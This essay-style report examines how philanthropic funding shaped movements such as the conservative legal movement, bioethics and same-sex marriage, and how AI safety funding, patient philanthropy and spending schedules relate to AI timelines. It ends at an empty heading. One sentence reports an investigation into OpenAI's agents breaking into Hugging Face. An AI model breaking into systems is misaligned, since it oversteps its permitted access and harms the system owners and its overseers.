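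From the early 1980s the John M. Olin Foundation, which drew on a chemicals and munitions fortune, paid for law and economics programmes and centres at leading law schools. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had them, other schools felt pressure to keep up. Between 1986 and 1989 Olin-funded programmes opened at Stanford, Columbia, Berkeley and five other universities. From 1985 to 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million, or about $900,000 a year.

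The sum was small partly because the ideas were good and few scholars were working in the field. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, joked that he had earned tenure by pointing out to bankruptcy lawyers that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. A funder can't count on finding another subject where the first papers are so easy to write.

#### The Federalist Society

Conservative students who felt isolated at liberal law schools founded the Federalist Society in 1982. It organises debates, talks and conferences, first for students and later for practising lawyers too. Teles credits it with recruiting people, training them to argue and lead, and making conservative legal ideas respectable. Above all, it introduced them to one another, so that a Republican official looking for a judge or an assistant could find someone whose views people in the network already knew.

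These contacts were valuable, but Teles calls them by-products. Lawyers came because the debates were interesting, and fewer serious people would probably have come if the society had advertised itself as a recruiting agency for judges. The debates also changed what conservatives believed. Conservatives moved from demanding that judges simply show restraint to seeking what the framers of the constitution had intended. By the time Teles wrote, they had settled on the original public meaning of its words.

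Money alone doesn't explain the movement's success. Republican presidents had to win elections before they could appoint judges. Corporations also had their own reasons to support judges who were sceptical of regulation. Muehlhauser similarly thinks free-market economics spread largely because its policies benefited rich people who could pay to promote it. Future generations can't pay people to advocate for them.

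### Teles's advice to funders

Donors most often cite the advice to practise **spread betting**, which means making many small grants to different people, expecting most to fail, and giving more to those who do well. Philanthropy Daily names three foundation presidents who worked this way: James Piereson of Olin, Michael Joyce of Bradley, and Richard Larry of Sarah Scaife. All three stayed in office for decades, so they could see a grantee fail several times before deciding whether to give up.

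The funders also relied on **subjective evaluation**. They knew the people they funded, listened to what others in the movement said about them, and trusted their own judgement over numerical targets. Teles thinks this suits a goal such as changing the climate of legal opinion, because the most important results are hard to count. For example, a foundation that paid the regional law firms by the number of briefs they filed would have wrongly thought they were doing very well.

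Donors who rely on what friends say about other friends may keep funding a failing project for years because they like the people running it. The conservative foundations had some protection against this favouritism because they were willing to circulate a report that attacked most of what they had funded. Teles lists this honesty first among his lessons. It is still hard to judge programmes whose results take decades. *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* also discusses a separate Olin programme, which gave conservatives a year or two of paid research time before they applied for teaching posts. *The John M. Olin Fellowships and the Advancement of Conservatism* (2010) records that Teles thought it was still too early to tell whether that programme had worked.

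Teles also warned against making "carbon copies" of conservative organisations. The Federalist Society worked because it addressed a particular weakness, the isolation of conservative students. A movement with many student groups but nobody who can draft a regulation would gain little from another student group. He added that change seldom came from existing organisations, which tended to adapt late or not at all. If he is right, a funder has to keep paying for new organisations even when the old ones are respected and ask for more money.

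### Bioethics and same-sex marriage

Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, shows how much a little funding can do in a field that others avoid. In the 1960s, heart transplants and then scandals over experiments on patients raised questions that American doctors mostly preferred not to discuss. The American Medical Association left ethics to each doctor's conscience. In 1972, none of the 94 medical schools that answered a survey required a course in the subject.

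Theologians and philosophers took up bioethics, and foundations paid for much of their work. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, which soon published the field's leading journal. The Kennedy Foundation paid for the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, which opened in 1971 and within three years had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Early members of the institute wrote the standard textbook. When government commissions and courts needed advice in the 1970s and 1980s, these theologians and philosophers were the recognised experts. The share of medical schools requiring a course in medical ethics or bioethics had reached 84 per cent by 1984.

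Muehlhauser estimates that all this took $10 million to $20 million, from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He calls the funders lucky and thinks the field would have grown much more slowly without them, though he isn't certain. A comparison with Europe suggests the American doctors' absence mattered as much as the money. European doctors faced the same new technologies, but their professional bodies kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists there had much less influence. People still debate whether the American outcome was an improvement.

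The campaign for same-sex marriage cost more and faced organised opposition throughout. In 2001 the Evelyn and Walter Haas, Jr. Fund in San Francisco gave the lawyer Evan Wolfson a $2.5 million grant, which he used to start Freedom to Marry. In 2004 several foundations formed a joint fund, the Civil Marriage Collaborative. The Proteus Fund, which hosted it, later reported that the collaborative and its members had spent $153 million over eleven years. Ballot campaigns were an additional expense, and the two sides in California's 2008 referendum alone spent about $80 million.

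The joint fund helped the movement keep to a plan through repeated defeats. In 2005 the main gay rights groups agreed to aim for marriage in ten states, civil unions in ten more, and smaller gains in the other thirty, before asking the Supreme Court to settle the matter. But voters in about thirty states banned same-sex marriage. After the loss in California, funders paid for research into what had gone wrong. Campaigners learned that undecided voters responded more to talk of love and commitment than of legal rights and benefits. They won all four state votes in November 2012, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in 2015.

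As with bioethics, funding was only one cause of the change. Gallup found that American support for same-sex marriage rose from 27 per cent in 1996 to 60 per cent in 2015, and it was rising in other Western countries too, as more gay people lived openly and younger voters replaced older ones. The funders probably brought the result forward, but nobody knows by how many years.

### Movement capture

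**Movement capture** happens when a funder's priorities displace those of the movement it pays for. The political scientist Megan Ming Francis developed the idea in a 2019 article on the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), the leading American civil rights organisation of the early twentieth century.

In the 1910s and 1920s the NAACP was short of money and campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. In 1922 Charles Garland used an inheritance he did not want to create a foundation known as the Garland Fund. Most of its directors were white radicals who cared chiefly about workers. In 1930 the fund promised the NAACP $100,000 for a legal campaign in which segregated schools were a central target, but because of the Depression it paid only a fraction of this. Francis reads the correspondence as showing that the fund steered a reluctant NAACP away from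 fighting mob violence and towards education. The fund did not need to give orders, because organisations that cannot pay their staff learn to propose work that their donors like.

The legal historian John Fabian Witt disputes this account. James Weldon Johnson, who led the NAACP in the 1920s, was also a director of the Garland Fund, and Witt thinks Johnson and his colleagues used the fund for a strategy they had helped to design. The NAACP also kept lobbying for a federal law against lynching through the 1930s, and the school cases eventually led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

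Francis is concerned with who made the choice and what black Americans lost when protection from violence became a lower priority, so that victory does not refute the argument. Johnson's seat on the board does not settle the matter either, since a director can persuade a fund and also adapt to it. The two accounts agree that the NAACP had few other sources for that much money, which is the condition that makes capture likely. Horowitz made much the same complaint about conservative law firms, which took money from businesses and ended up arguing their cases.

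### When a large funder leaves

A movement can also suffer because its donor loses interest. The MacArthur Foundation had funded work on nuclear weapons policy since the 1980s. By common estimates it supplied between a third and a half of all foundation money in the field, and more than half in some years. In 2021 it announced that it would leave, and it set aside about $30 million for final grants. Seven months later Russia invaded Ukraine, and research groups were looking for new donors while the risk of nuclear war was back in the news.

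MacArthur had commissioned an evaluation, which found no clear path to the programme's main goal of reducing the world's stocks of weapons-usable material. By that standard, leaving was reasonable. But the goal depended on governments that no grantee controlled, and much of the field's value lay in keeping experts employed until those governments were ready to act. The patient funders Teles describes would have asked whether the people working in the field were still good. In MacArthur's defence, no foundation can fund everything for ever, and MacArthur gave more notice than many funders do.

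AI safety had a more abrupt shock in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had set up a fund that promised large sums to AI and biosecurity projects. The fund's staff resigned, saying they probably could not honour many of those promises. In KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the head of one animal welfare charity says that effective altruists, the donors and charities closest to Bankman-Fried, have since learned not to depend too heavily on one funder.

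American environmental groups show how a movement can reduce its dependence on a few funders. Foundations gave start-up money to nearly all the organisations founded in the 1960s and early 1970s, but the largest groups came to rely mainly on individual supporters. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Recruiting on that scale is easier for a group that protects forests and rivers, which people can visit, than for one that works on risks from future technology.

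### Who funds AI safety

AI safety, the effort to prevent advanced AI from causing serious harm, still depends on a few rich donors. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest for applicants and donors, covers eleven funders. The table shows six of them, including the five with the largest expected budgets.

| Funder | Source of the money | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna | $400 million | $1 billion |
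| Longview Philanthropy | Large donors whom it advises | $60 million | $350 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | A Swiss nonprofit that also makes investments | $30 million | $100 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Wendy Schmidt | $10 million | $20 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | Shares in OpenAI | None | $250 million |

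Many of these figures are the compiler's estimates, and some money is counted twice because funders give to each other. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published by Coefficient Giving, gives slightly different figures for the funder's technical, security and field-building grants: $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and more than $1 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in August 2026, about as much as in all of 2025.

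Several of Coefficient Giving's new grants last more than a year. Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI, will receive $68 million over three years, and Redwood Research, a technical laboratory, will receive more than $70 million over two. The largest grant, $160 million, went to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution. But Coefficient Giving is hurrying because it thinks transformative AI could arrive within a few years. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it, and one $10 million grant took 12 days from the first conversation.

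Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) argues for starting early. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a student side project that trained people for AI safety work. The project had five fellows in its first group and no permanent full-time staff. By its own figures, the project, now called MATS, takes around 100 scholars at a time, and over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety. Some of those alumni would have entered the field without it.

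The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is potentially much richer. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) valued its 26 per cent stake in the company at about $130 billion. The foundation granted only $7.6 million in 2024, but in March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, for health research and jobs as well as AI risks. It has also pledged $25 billion, though WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) notes that the foundation gave no time frame. Some of its spending has little to do with safety. For example, OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) announced $50 million in October 2026 for 163 local nonprofits, many of them arts groups, newsrooms and community services.

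The AI company Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. It has given 5 per cent of its shares to a fund that it owns, and it matches the shares employees donate. Its seven founders have promised 80 per cent of their holdings. The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new 'public benefit fund'* puts these three commitments together at roughly 20 per cent of the company.

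Nobody knows how much of this will go to AI safety. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) gives the example of helping workers displaced by AI, and the company has published no timetable for spending the fund. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and that the founders may have to wait until November for some of theirs. The share prospectus describes the founders' pledges, worth $112 billion at the offer price, as revocable and not legally binding.

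Past promises of this kind give some reason for caution. About 200 of the richest Americans have signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise to give away at least half their wealth. Bradach's *Slow Philanthropy* cites research finding that fewer than half of the signatories who have died met that threshold, though estate records are incomplete.

The older foundations have mostly focused on AI issues other than catastrophic risk. In October 2025, MacArthur, Ford and eight others pledged $500 million over five years, mainly to address AI's effects on democracy, work, education and culture. Some of that money may also reduce catastrophic risk, for example by strengthening the bodies that regulate AI companies, but few of these foundations treat reducing that risk as their main purpose.

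### Concentration and conflicts of interest

Coefficient Giving supplied more than 70 per cent of the 2025 money in the bulletin's list. Its share would fall to about 56 per cent in 2026 on the bulletin's expectations, because other donors are growing faster. The field would still depend more on one funder than nuclear policy did on MacArthur in most years. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, has warned his staff against the common trap of thinking a funder has all the answers and treating grantees almost as subcontractors. A funder can also capture a field without being arrogant, because researchers who know that one office decides most grants will be tempted to study what that office finds interesting.

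Much of the new money also comes from the industry that the field is supposed to watch. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. In Anthropic's first three days of trading, the estimated value of its charitable commitments, excluding the founders' pledges, fell by $12 billion, which is more than the $8 billion or so that Coefficient Giving has directed to all its causes since 2014. A charity that hires staff expecting gifts of AI shares could have to dismiss them after a bad quarter.

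Funders' stakes in AI companies can also create conflicts of interest. A grant from the OpenAI Foundation that led to strict new rules for AI companies could reduce the value of the foundation's own endowment. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's programme on AI risks. Tallinn and Moskovitz were both early investors in Anthropic. According to KSL, Moskovitz and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally, but the stake still makes more money available for their causes when Anthropic does well.

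In August 2026, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood's main funder had backed OpenAI's rival. Nothing suggests that this connection affected the findings, but OpenAI could have raised it if the findings had been harsher. Donors also don't necessarily choose what to fund based on their investments. Tallinn's stated priorities include speed limits and off-switches for AI, neither of which would obviously enrich an AI investor.

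One partial remedy is for the funder to let somebody else choose the grants. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes OpenAI's contribution to the Alignment Project, a research fund run by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute selects the projects, and OpenAI says its money does not influence the choice. Researchers can therefore take the money without pleasing the company, although OpenAI can still decide whether to give again.

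## Whether to spend now or invest for later

A donor who wants to reduce long-term risks can give money away this year or keep it invested, which could pay for more work in ten, fifty or two hundred years. **Patient philanthropy** means investing money now to give a larger sum later, whereas patient funding pays for work now.

The appeal of investing for later is compound growth. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020) calculate that $1,000 growing at 5 per cent a year would be worth about $17 million after 200 years. Their podcast guest, the Oxford economist Philip Trammell, who has done most of the formal work on the subject, adds that later donors will know more. For example, nobody could have paid for anti-malarial bed nets two centuries ago, when medicine had no theory of germs.

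### The break-even rule

The simplest model needs three yearly rates. The return on investments after inflation is *r*. The rise in the cost of doing a given amount of good is *g*. The **hazard rate**, *h*, is the yearly chance of an event that makes later spending useless or impossible, such as confiscation of the fund or human extinction. Waiting *t* years multiplies the expected impact of a dollar by

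exp((*r* − *g* − *h*)*t*)

where exp is the exponential function. Waiting therefore pays if *r* is greater than *g* and *h* together. With a return of 5 per cent, costs rising by 1 per cent and a hazard of 2 per cent, a dollar does about 2.7 times as much expected good after 50 years. Now add a 10 per cent yearly chance of a deadline, after which the money can no longer affect the outcome. The net rate falls to minus 8 per cent, and a dollar kept for ten years does only about 0.45 times as much good.

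The forum post *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* applies historical figures to a model of this kind, for cash gifts to the very poor. Global shares have returned about 5.2 per cent a year after inflation over 125 years. The income threshold for the poorest tenth of humanity has grown by 2.62 per cent a year over the last 35. If both trends continued, a gift invested for 50 years would do about 3.5 times as much good as one made today, before accounting for the risk of losing the money.

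*RPTP Is a Strong Reason to Consider Giving Later* (Trammell, 2018) also gives a theoretical reason to expect *r* to exceed *g*. RPTP is the rate of pure time preference, meaning how much less people care about a benefit merely because it comes later. Suppose investors demand a 7 per cent annual return, and 2 points of that compensate them for impatience. The cost of producing a given amount of welfare then rises by only 5 per cent a year, so a patient donor gains 2 per cent a year by waiting.

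Trammell argues that, over a long period, the cost of doing good can't rise faster than that, because a donor could always give money to ordinary investors to spend on themselves. He limits the argument to gifts that raise people's welfare at the time of spending, so it doesn't cover research. He also accepts that it fails if people have no pure time preference. Apparent impatience may only be sensible doubt about whether the future payment will arrive.

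### How much to spend each year

Under the break-even rule, a funder should either give everything now or give nothing yet, because the rule treats every dollar spent in a year as equally useful. In practice, a funder pays for the best projects first, so the value of an extra dollar falls as the year's spending rises.

The symbol *η* (eta) measures how fast it falls. If *η* is 1, doubling the year's spending halves the value of the next dollar, and if *η* is 2 it cuts that value to a quarter. The discount rate, *δ* (delta), is how much less the funder values a result for each year's delay. For a funder with no impatience, *δ* is just the hazard rate. Trammell (2024), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, gives the standard solution for a sole funder. The best **spend rate**, the share of its wealth that a funder gives away each year, is constant and equal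 to

*r* − (*r* − *δ*)/*η*

When *η* is 1, the two *r*s cancel and the spend rate is *δ*. If the cost of doing good is rising, *r* in this formula should be the return minus *g*. The table uses the earlier figures, with *r* at 4 per cent and *δ* at 2 per cent without the deadline and 12 per cent with it.

| *η* | Spend rate without the deadline | Spend rate with the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No best rate; it always pays to wait longer | 20% |
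| 1 | 2% | 12% |
| 2 | 3% | 8% |

A deadline raises the spending rate in every row, but never to 100 per cent. A funder who spent 12 per cent of the fund a year and earned returns of 4 per cent would use up half of it in about nine years. In the first row, the funder should invest for ever and never give, a paradox that Trammell had noticed in 2018. He answered that something eventually ends the opportunity to keep investing, such as the state seizing the money or the fund growing so large that good investments run out.

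Donors disagree about *δ* even when they agree about the risks. Trammell cites a survey of effective altruist donors in which 44 per cent of the 377 who answered reported no pure time preference and 10 per cent reported a rate of 5 per cent a year or more.

### A patient funder among impatient ones

Most causes have more than one funder. When a patient and an impatient funder care about the same good, each has to consider what the other will do. In Trammell's model, the impatient funder pays for everything at first, and the patient one pays for everything after a certain date. Before that date, total spending is already higher than the patient funder would choose, so it does better to save an extra dollar for later, when funding would otherwise be scarcer.

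The wait can be long. In one example, both funders fix their schedules at the start, *η* is 1, and the impatient funder discounts at 5 per cent and the patient one at 1 per cent. If they begin with equal wealth, the patient funder starts spending after about 36 years. The wait rises to about 79 years if the impatient funder is ten times richer, and to about 124 years if it is a hundred times richer. For a goal as broad as raising human consumption in general, Trammell has put the wait at roughly a thousand years, though he grants that the fund would probably not last that long.

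The arrangement favours impatient funders, who can spend even faster knowing that the patient funder will pay later. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell, 2020) suggests a way to limit this. Once the patient funder is rich enough, it can subsidise impatient funders to delay some of their spending. Until then, it often does best to invest everything.

Laws that force charities to pay out a minimum each year interfere with this strategy. American private foundations generally have to distribute about 5 per cent of their assets annually, so one that earns 5 per cent after inflation does not grow. Trammell shows that for a very small patient funder, in a cause where impatient funders provide most of the money, such a rule is almost as bad as confiscation, because the funder has to spend when others are already spending more than it thinks best.

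Donor-advised funds, American accounts that give donors a tax deduction now and let them choose the charities later, held almost $150 billion by 2020. Two senators proposed payout rules for them in 2021, and critics see the accounts as a way of withholding money from charity. Trammell replies that patient donors would also hold money back, and for good reasons. That may not persuade someone who thinks charities need the money now and the public has already paid for it through the tax deduction.

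One small fund now tries to practise patient philanthropy. It started in 2021 with $1 million from donors including Jaan Tallinn and a goal of $100 million, according to Inside Philanthropy (2021). Trammell, who sits on its management committee, expects it to do the most good when need rises sharply or other funding falls. Funding for nuclear policy fell in this way when MacArthur left the field in 2021, though $1 million would have replaced very little of MacArthur's funding.

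### Objections to waiting

Some objections are reasons to use a higher value of *h*. Trustees may drift from the founder's aims, or a government may take the money. A commenter on *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* suggests subtracting such risks from the return, so that a 1 per cent yearly chance of loss reduces a 5.2 per cent return to 4.2 per cent. This works if the risk stays the same as the fund grows, but a foundation that held a noticeable share of national wealth would be an obvious target for legislators. Voters might reasonably think that nobody should hold so much power on behalf of a donor who died two centuries ago. Many countries already limit how long a trust can accumulate income.

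Another objection, concerning *g*, is that the best opportunities may disappear while the donor waits. In the 1960s childhood vaccination and iodised salt were extremely cheap ways to help people, and most of that work is now done. The post's author answers that GiveWell, which evaluates charities, found more very good opportunities between 2015 and 2018, not fewer. But three years is a short period compared with the decline in easy wins since the 1960s.

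Critics also argue that giving now lets the recipients decide whether to invest. If a donor invested $10 billion for the world's poorest people at 7 per cent, it would grow to $8.68 trillion in a hundred years. But if the recipients were given the $10 billion today, they could buy the same shares and end up with the same sum. If they would rather spend it on food or a roof, that is presumably because it does them more good. On this view, the future gift only looks larger. Trammell replies that people are impatient and care too little about their descendants, so a donor who cares equally about every generation should be more patient than the recipients are. This position is consistent, but it requires the donor to overrule the people the money is meant to help.

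The critics also compare how many lives the money would save. At GiveWell's estimates of $3,000 to $5,500 for each life saved, $10 billion would save at least 1.8 million people now. If the poorest countries became as rich in a century as the United States is today, saving a life there might cost $7.5 million, and the $8.68 trillion from investing the money would save about 1.16 million people, or 36 per cent fewer. Waiting fails the break-even rule in this example because the cost of saving a life rises by about 7.5 per cent a year and the investments return only 7 per cent. The result is sensitive to the future cost, and at $4.5 million a life, waiting would save more people.

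Neither calculation settles whether to spend now or invest for later when the aim is to reduce long-term risks, because people who have not been born can't invest a gift made today, and nobody knows how the cost of reducing the chance of a catastrophe changes over time.

### Which work to do first

The same question arises for people's time. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, the philosopher Toby Ord asked when an hour of work on existential risk (risks to humanity's survival or its whole future) is most valuable. One reason to wait is what he called nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that AI took another form, or that the companies would have done the work anyway. Ord thought specific research done early could have less than a tenth of the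 expected value of the same research done later.

Other kinds of work lose value if delayed. Correcting a mistaken course early saves more effort than correcting it late. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every later year. So does building a movement, and Ord guessed that an hour spent on it early could well produce a hundred hours of later work. He was less sure about research in which each stage has to finish before the next can begin, which he called serial depth, because he did not know how many years ahead it had to start.

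He concluded that people should focus on course-setting, self-improvement and growth in the early years, and on direct work as the danger approached. But some research has to come early, to find out whether the risk is real and to make the subject respectable enough to attract academics.

This makes field-building a way of investing for later, with a return that a funder can compare with the stock market's. Suppose that a field grows by 20 per cent a year because its members recruit and train others. After ten years it is about six times as large, whereas money invested at 5 per cent has grown by about 63 per cent. This comparison overstates the return on field-building, because growth slows once the people most likely to join have joined, and because some of them would have joined without encouragement. Ord also warned that recruiting too fast could change a movement's values or make it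 more likely to collapse. Still, a donor who pays to train researchers may earn a higher return than one who buys shares.

When Ord wrote, a survey of experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI, and the median among leading researchers was 2050. He assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. If AI arrives sooner than that, the period for direct work has already begun.

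### A model of spending on AI safety

Trammell's formulas treat the deadline as one number. In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) centred their model on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. In the model, one funder controls all the money for AI safety and each year divides it between saving, research and influence. Research means knowledge, trained people and safe systems, while influence means some control over how companies and governments develop AI.

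Money grows with interest, and spending turns it into research and influence at a diminishing rate. By their guess, doubling the research budget makes research grow only 1.23 times as fast, and for influence the figure is 1.15. Influence also fades, with a half-life of about 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The two stocks combine into a measure of preparedness, *S*. If AGI arrives in a given year, the chance that it goes well is

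1 / (1 + exp(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

This is an S-shaped curve. The constant *S*₀ is the level of preparedness that gives an even chance, and *l* sets how steep the curve is. The model multiplies this chance by the probability of AGI arriving in that year, discounts it by 2 per cent a year for other catastrophes, and adds up the results for all years. A computer then searches for the spending schedule with the highest total.

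The table gives the resulting average spend rates for 2022 to 2030. The three levels of difficulty correspond to chances of success of 25, 10 and 4 per cent if AGI had arrived in 2022.

| Difficulty of making AGI safe | Median arrival 2030 | Median arrival 2040 | Median arrival 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | About 25% | About 18% | About 15% |
| Medium | About 30% | About 12% | About 10% |
| Hard | About 35% | About 8% | About 5 to 6.5% |

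Because of the S-shaped curve, difficulty has opposite effects at the two ends of the table. If the problem is hard and decades remain, a funder does better to save until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. If only a few years remain, there is no time to save, so a harder problem calls for faster spending. Cook and Corlouer estimate that actual spending in 2022 was no more than 3 per cent a year, below every figure in the table. That estimate is now out of date, since Coefficient Giving alone expects to spend about six times as much in this area in 2026 as it did in 2024.

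The model has about 40 adjustable inputs, and Cook says he spent at least five minutes on each, "sometimes no more". One input, the movement's estimated wealth of $32.3 billion, included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange collapsed the following month. In the modelers' own tests, a smaller fund and slower growth each lower the best spending rate.

At the end of November 2022, Cook added a more cautious version that draws nearly all the inputs at random from a range and allows the fund to lose value. In this version, the best fixed rate was 4 to 6 per cent a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was about 8 per cent before and 6 per cent after. These numbers are probably a better guide than the 35 per cent in the corner of the table, though they came from few samples.

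Other simplifications are harder to fix. The model leaves out research that the funder did not pay for, which Cook and Corlouer consider its biggest weakness. It also assumes that the funder cannot delay AGI and that money left over after AGI arrives has no value. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a separate model that does value leftover money, and in that model, too, the funder should spend faster if AGI will arrive earlier.

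Cook and Corlouer also tested a warning period, in which funders know that AGI is close and can spend some of what they have left. Being able to spend 10 per cent of the money over six months raised the value of the whole plan by 36 per cent. A funder whose wealth is in shares that it can't yet sell would miss much of this benefit.

Overestimating how long AI will take to arrive does more harm to a funder's plans than underestimating it. *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) compares funders who are nearly certain of a medium or a short timeline. Switching to the right schedule improves the outcome by 40 per cent for a funder who wrongly expected a medium timeline, and by 20 per cent for one who wrongly expected a short one. On Cook's inputs, a funder who can't decide should lean towards spending sooner.

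### What current AI forecasts imply

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive differ by decades, partly because they concern different capabilities. The forecasting group AI Futures gives medians of 2028 to 2030 for an automated coder, a system that could take over the programming at an AI company. In a spring 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave 2050 for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100. The survey's definition of AGI is far more demanding than an automated coder, since the system must outperform all but the best professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

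Ord falls between them. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives a median date of 2038 for AI that doubles the pace of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His view had changed little by July 2026, when he told Wiblin that AGI could easily be more than a decade away.

The next table converts each median into a constant yearly hazard, counting from 2026. The spend rate adds 2 per cent for other hazards and assumes that *η* is 1. The last three columns give the chance that a project of the length shown finishes before the AI in question arrives.

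| Forecast | Median | Yearly hazard | Spend rate | 5 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures, automated coder (early) | 2028 | 35% | 37% | 18% | 3% | Near 0 |
| AI Futures, automated coder (late) | 2030 | 17% | 19% | 42% | 18% | Under 1% |
| Ord, transformative AI | 2038 | 6% | 8% | 75% | 56% | 18% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2050 | 3% | 5% | 87% | 75% | 42% |

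The first two rows overstate the urgency if the real deadline comes later than an automated coder. Laws and institutions may still matter after AI companies have stopped employing programmers. A constant hazard also understates how uncertain the forecasters are. Daniel Kokotajlo, who is known for expecting AI early, has a median of 2030 for systems that match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. But Ord reports that Kokotajlo also gives a 10 per cent chance that they arrive after 2050. A constant hazard with the same median would give less than 2 per cent. Ord's own 80 per cent range runs from 3 to 100 years.

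These odds determine how much better a slow project has to be than a quick one. With a median forecast of 2030, work that takes effect only after ten years must be nearly six times as valuable as work that takes effect at once. With 2038 the factor is about 1.8, and with 2050 about 1.3. Ord applies the same reasoning to writing a book, which he thinks takes about five years from the first plan to having an effect. He sees a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps about 80 per cent of its value. A doctorate or a programme for training students takes about as long, and remains reasonable on any of these forecasts except the earliest.

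Founding a research field or climbing to a senior post in government takes ten years or more. Ord first met Allan Dafoe about ten years before writing the essay, when Dafoe was trying to found the field of AI governance, which now has hundreds of practitioners. Starting such a field today would be a poor bet if the median forecast is 2030, but a fair one if it is 2038. Campaigns on the scale of women's suffrage or the British welfare state, which took more than sixty years, would probably finish too late under all four forecasts. Their methods are still usable where an organisation or a body of law already exists and needs only a few more years of work.

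Ord suspects that people who work on AI risk have gone beyond insuring against AI arriving early and are betting on it. He guesses that when someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they allow for AI. Waiting to see which forecast is right also has drawbacks. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* points out that some work that would be useful only if AI arrives late still has to begin now, and that research aimed at an early arrival also trains people who can turn to other problems if AI does not arrive early.

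## Keeping proposals ready for a crisis

The value of a slow project also depends on when governments are willing to act. The standard account of how that willingness arises is *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the political scientist John Kingdon. It is based on 247 interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington in the late 1970s.

Kingdon described three mostly separate streams. In the first, officials and the public come to see a condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the second, specialists make proposals and spend years criticising and revising them. The third is politics, which changes with elections, staff turnover and the public mood. A **policy window** is the short period when the three coincide, so that a large change can pass.

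Somebody usually has to connect the problem, the proposal and the political opportunity. In 1970 the Nixon administration wanted something to announce about rising medical costs, and Paul Ellwood, a Minnesota doctor, had a plan for prepaid care through what he called health maintenance organisations. He met federal officials that February. Nixon endorsed the idea a year later, and Congress passed a law promoting it in 1973.

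Policy windows close when officials feel they have dealt with the problem, when sympathetic ministers move on, or when nobody has anything to propose. Someone who starts drafting a proposal after a disaster may therefore finish too late. Kingdon thought a proposal could remain viable until a window opened if specialists found it workable, if it suited the values of the people who would adopt it, and if those people could defend its cost. However, his cases don't establish how often windows open, and windows are easier to recognise afterwards than at the time.

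### How often policy changes

Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009), in *Lobbying and Policy Change*, come closer to a base rate. They asked Washington lobbyists to name the last issue they had worked on. The resulting sample of 98 issues from 1999 to 2002 was weighted towards those that attracted the most lobbying, but ranged from famous issues such as trade with China to obscure ones such as the fees for social workers in nursing homes.

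Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues after about two years, or on six in ten after four years. Over the four years, the researchers counted more than twice as many significant policy changes as modest ones. When the change was significant, campaigners tended to get most or all of what they wanted.

These figures are a reason to persist, because it is normal for a group to have nothing to show after two years. Of the issues still unchanged at that point, about one in seven changed in the next two years. If that rate had continued, policy would have changed on about half the issues after six years and two-thirds after twelve. The Progressive Policy Institute's review of the book concluded that advocates need patience and must be ready when a rare opening comes. Most lobbyists seem to know this already, since there was activity on 62 of the 98 issues for at least six years.

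Persistence did not necessarily cause the changes. The president's position mattered a great deal. When the administration pushed for change, the estimated chance that defenders of an existing policy would keep it for two years fell from 88 to 29 per cent. When the administration defended the existing policy, the chance that challengers would win any change fell from 24 to 6 per cent. Money made less difference than most people expect, mainly because rich groups usually faced rich opponents. One side had a large advantage in resources on only 19 issues.

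A large change can also be short-lived. In 1997 the Clinton administration limited the land that mining companies could use for processing ore. The industry failed to overturn the rule in Congress, but George W. Bush's officials withdrew it after he took office in 2001.

### The free-market movement

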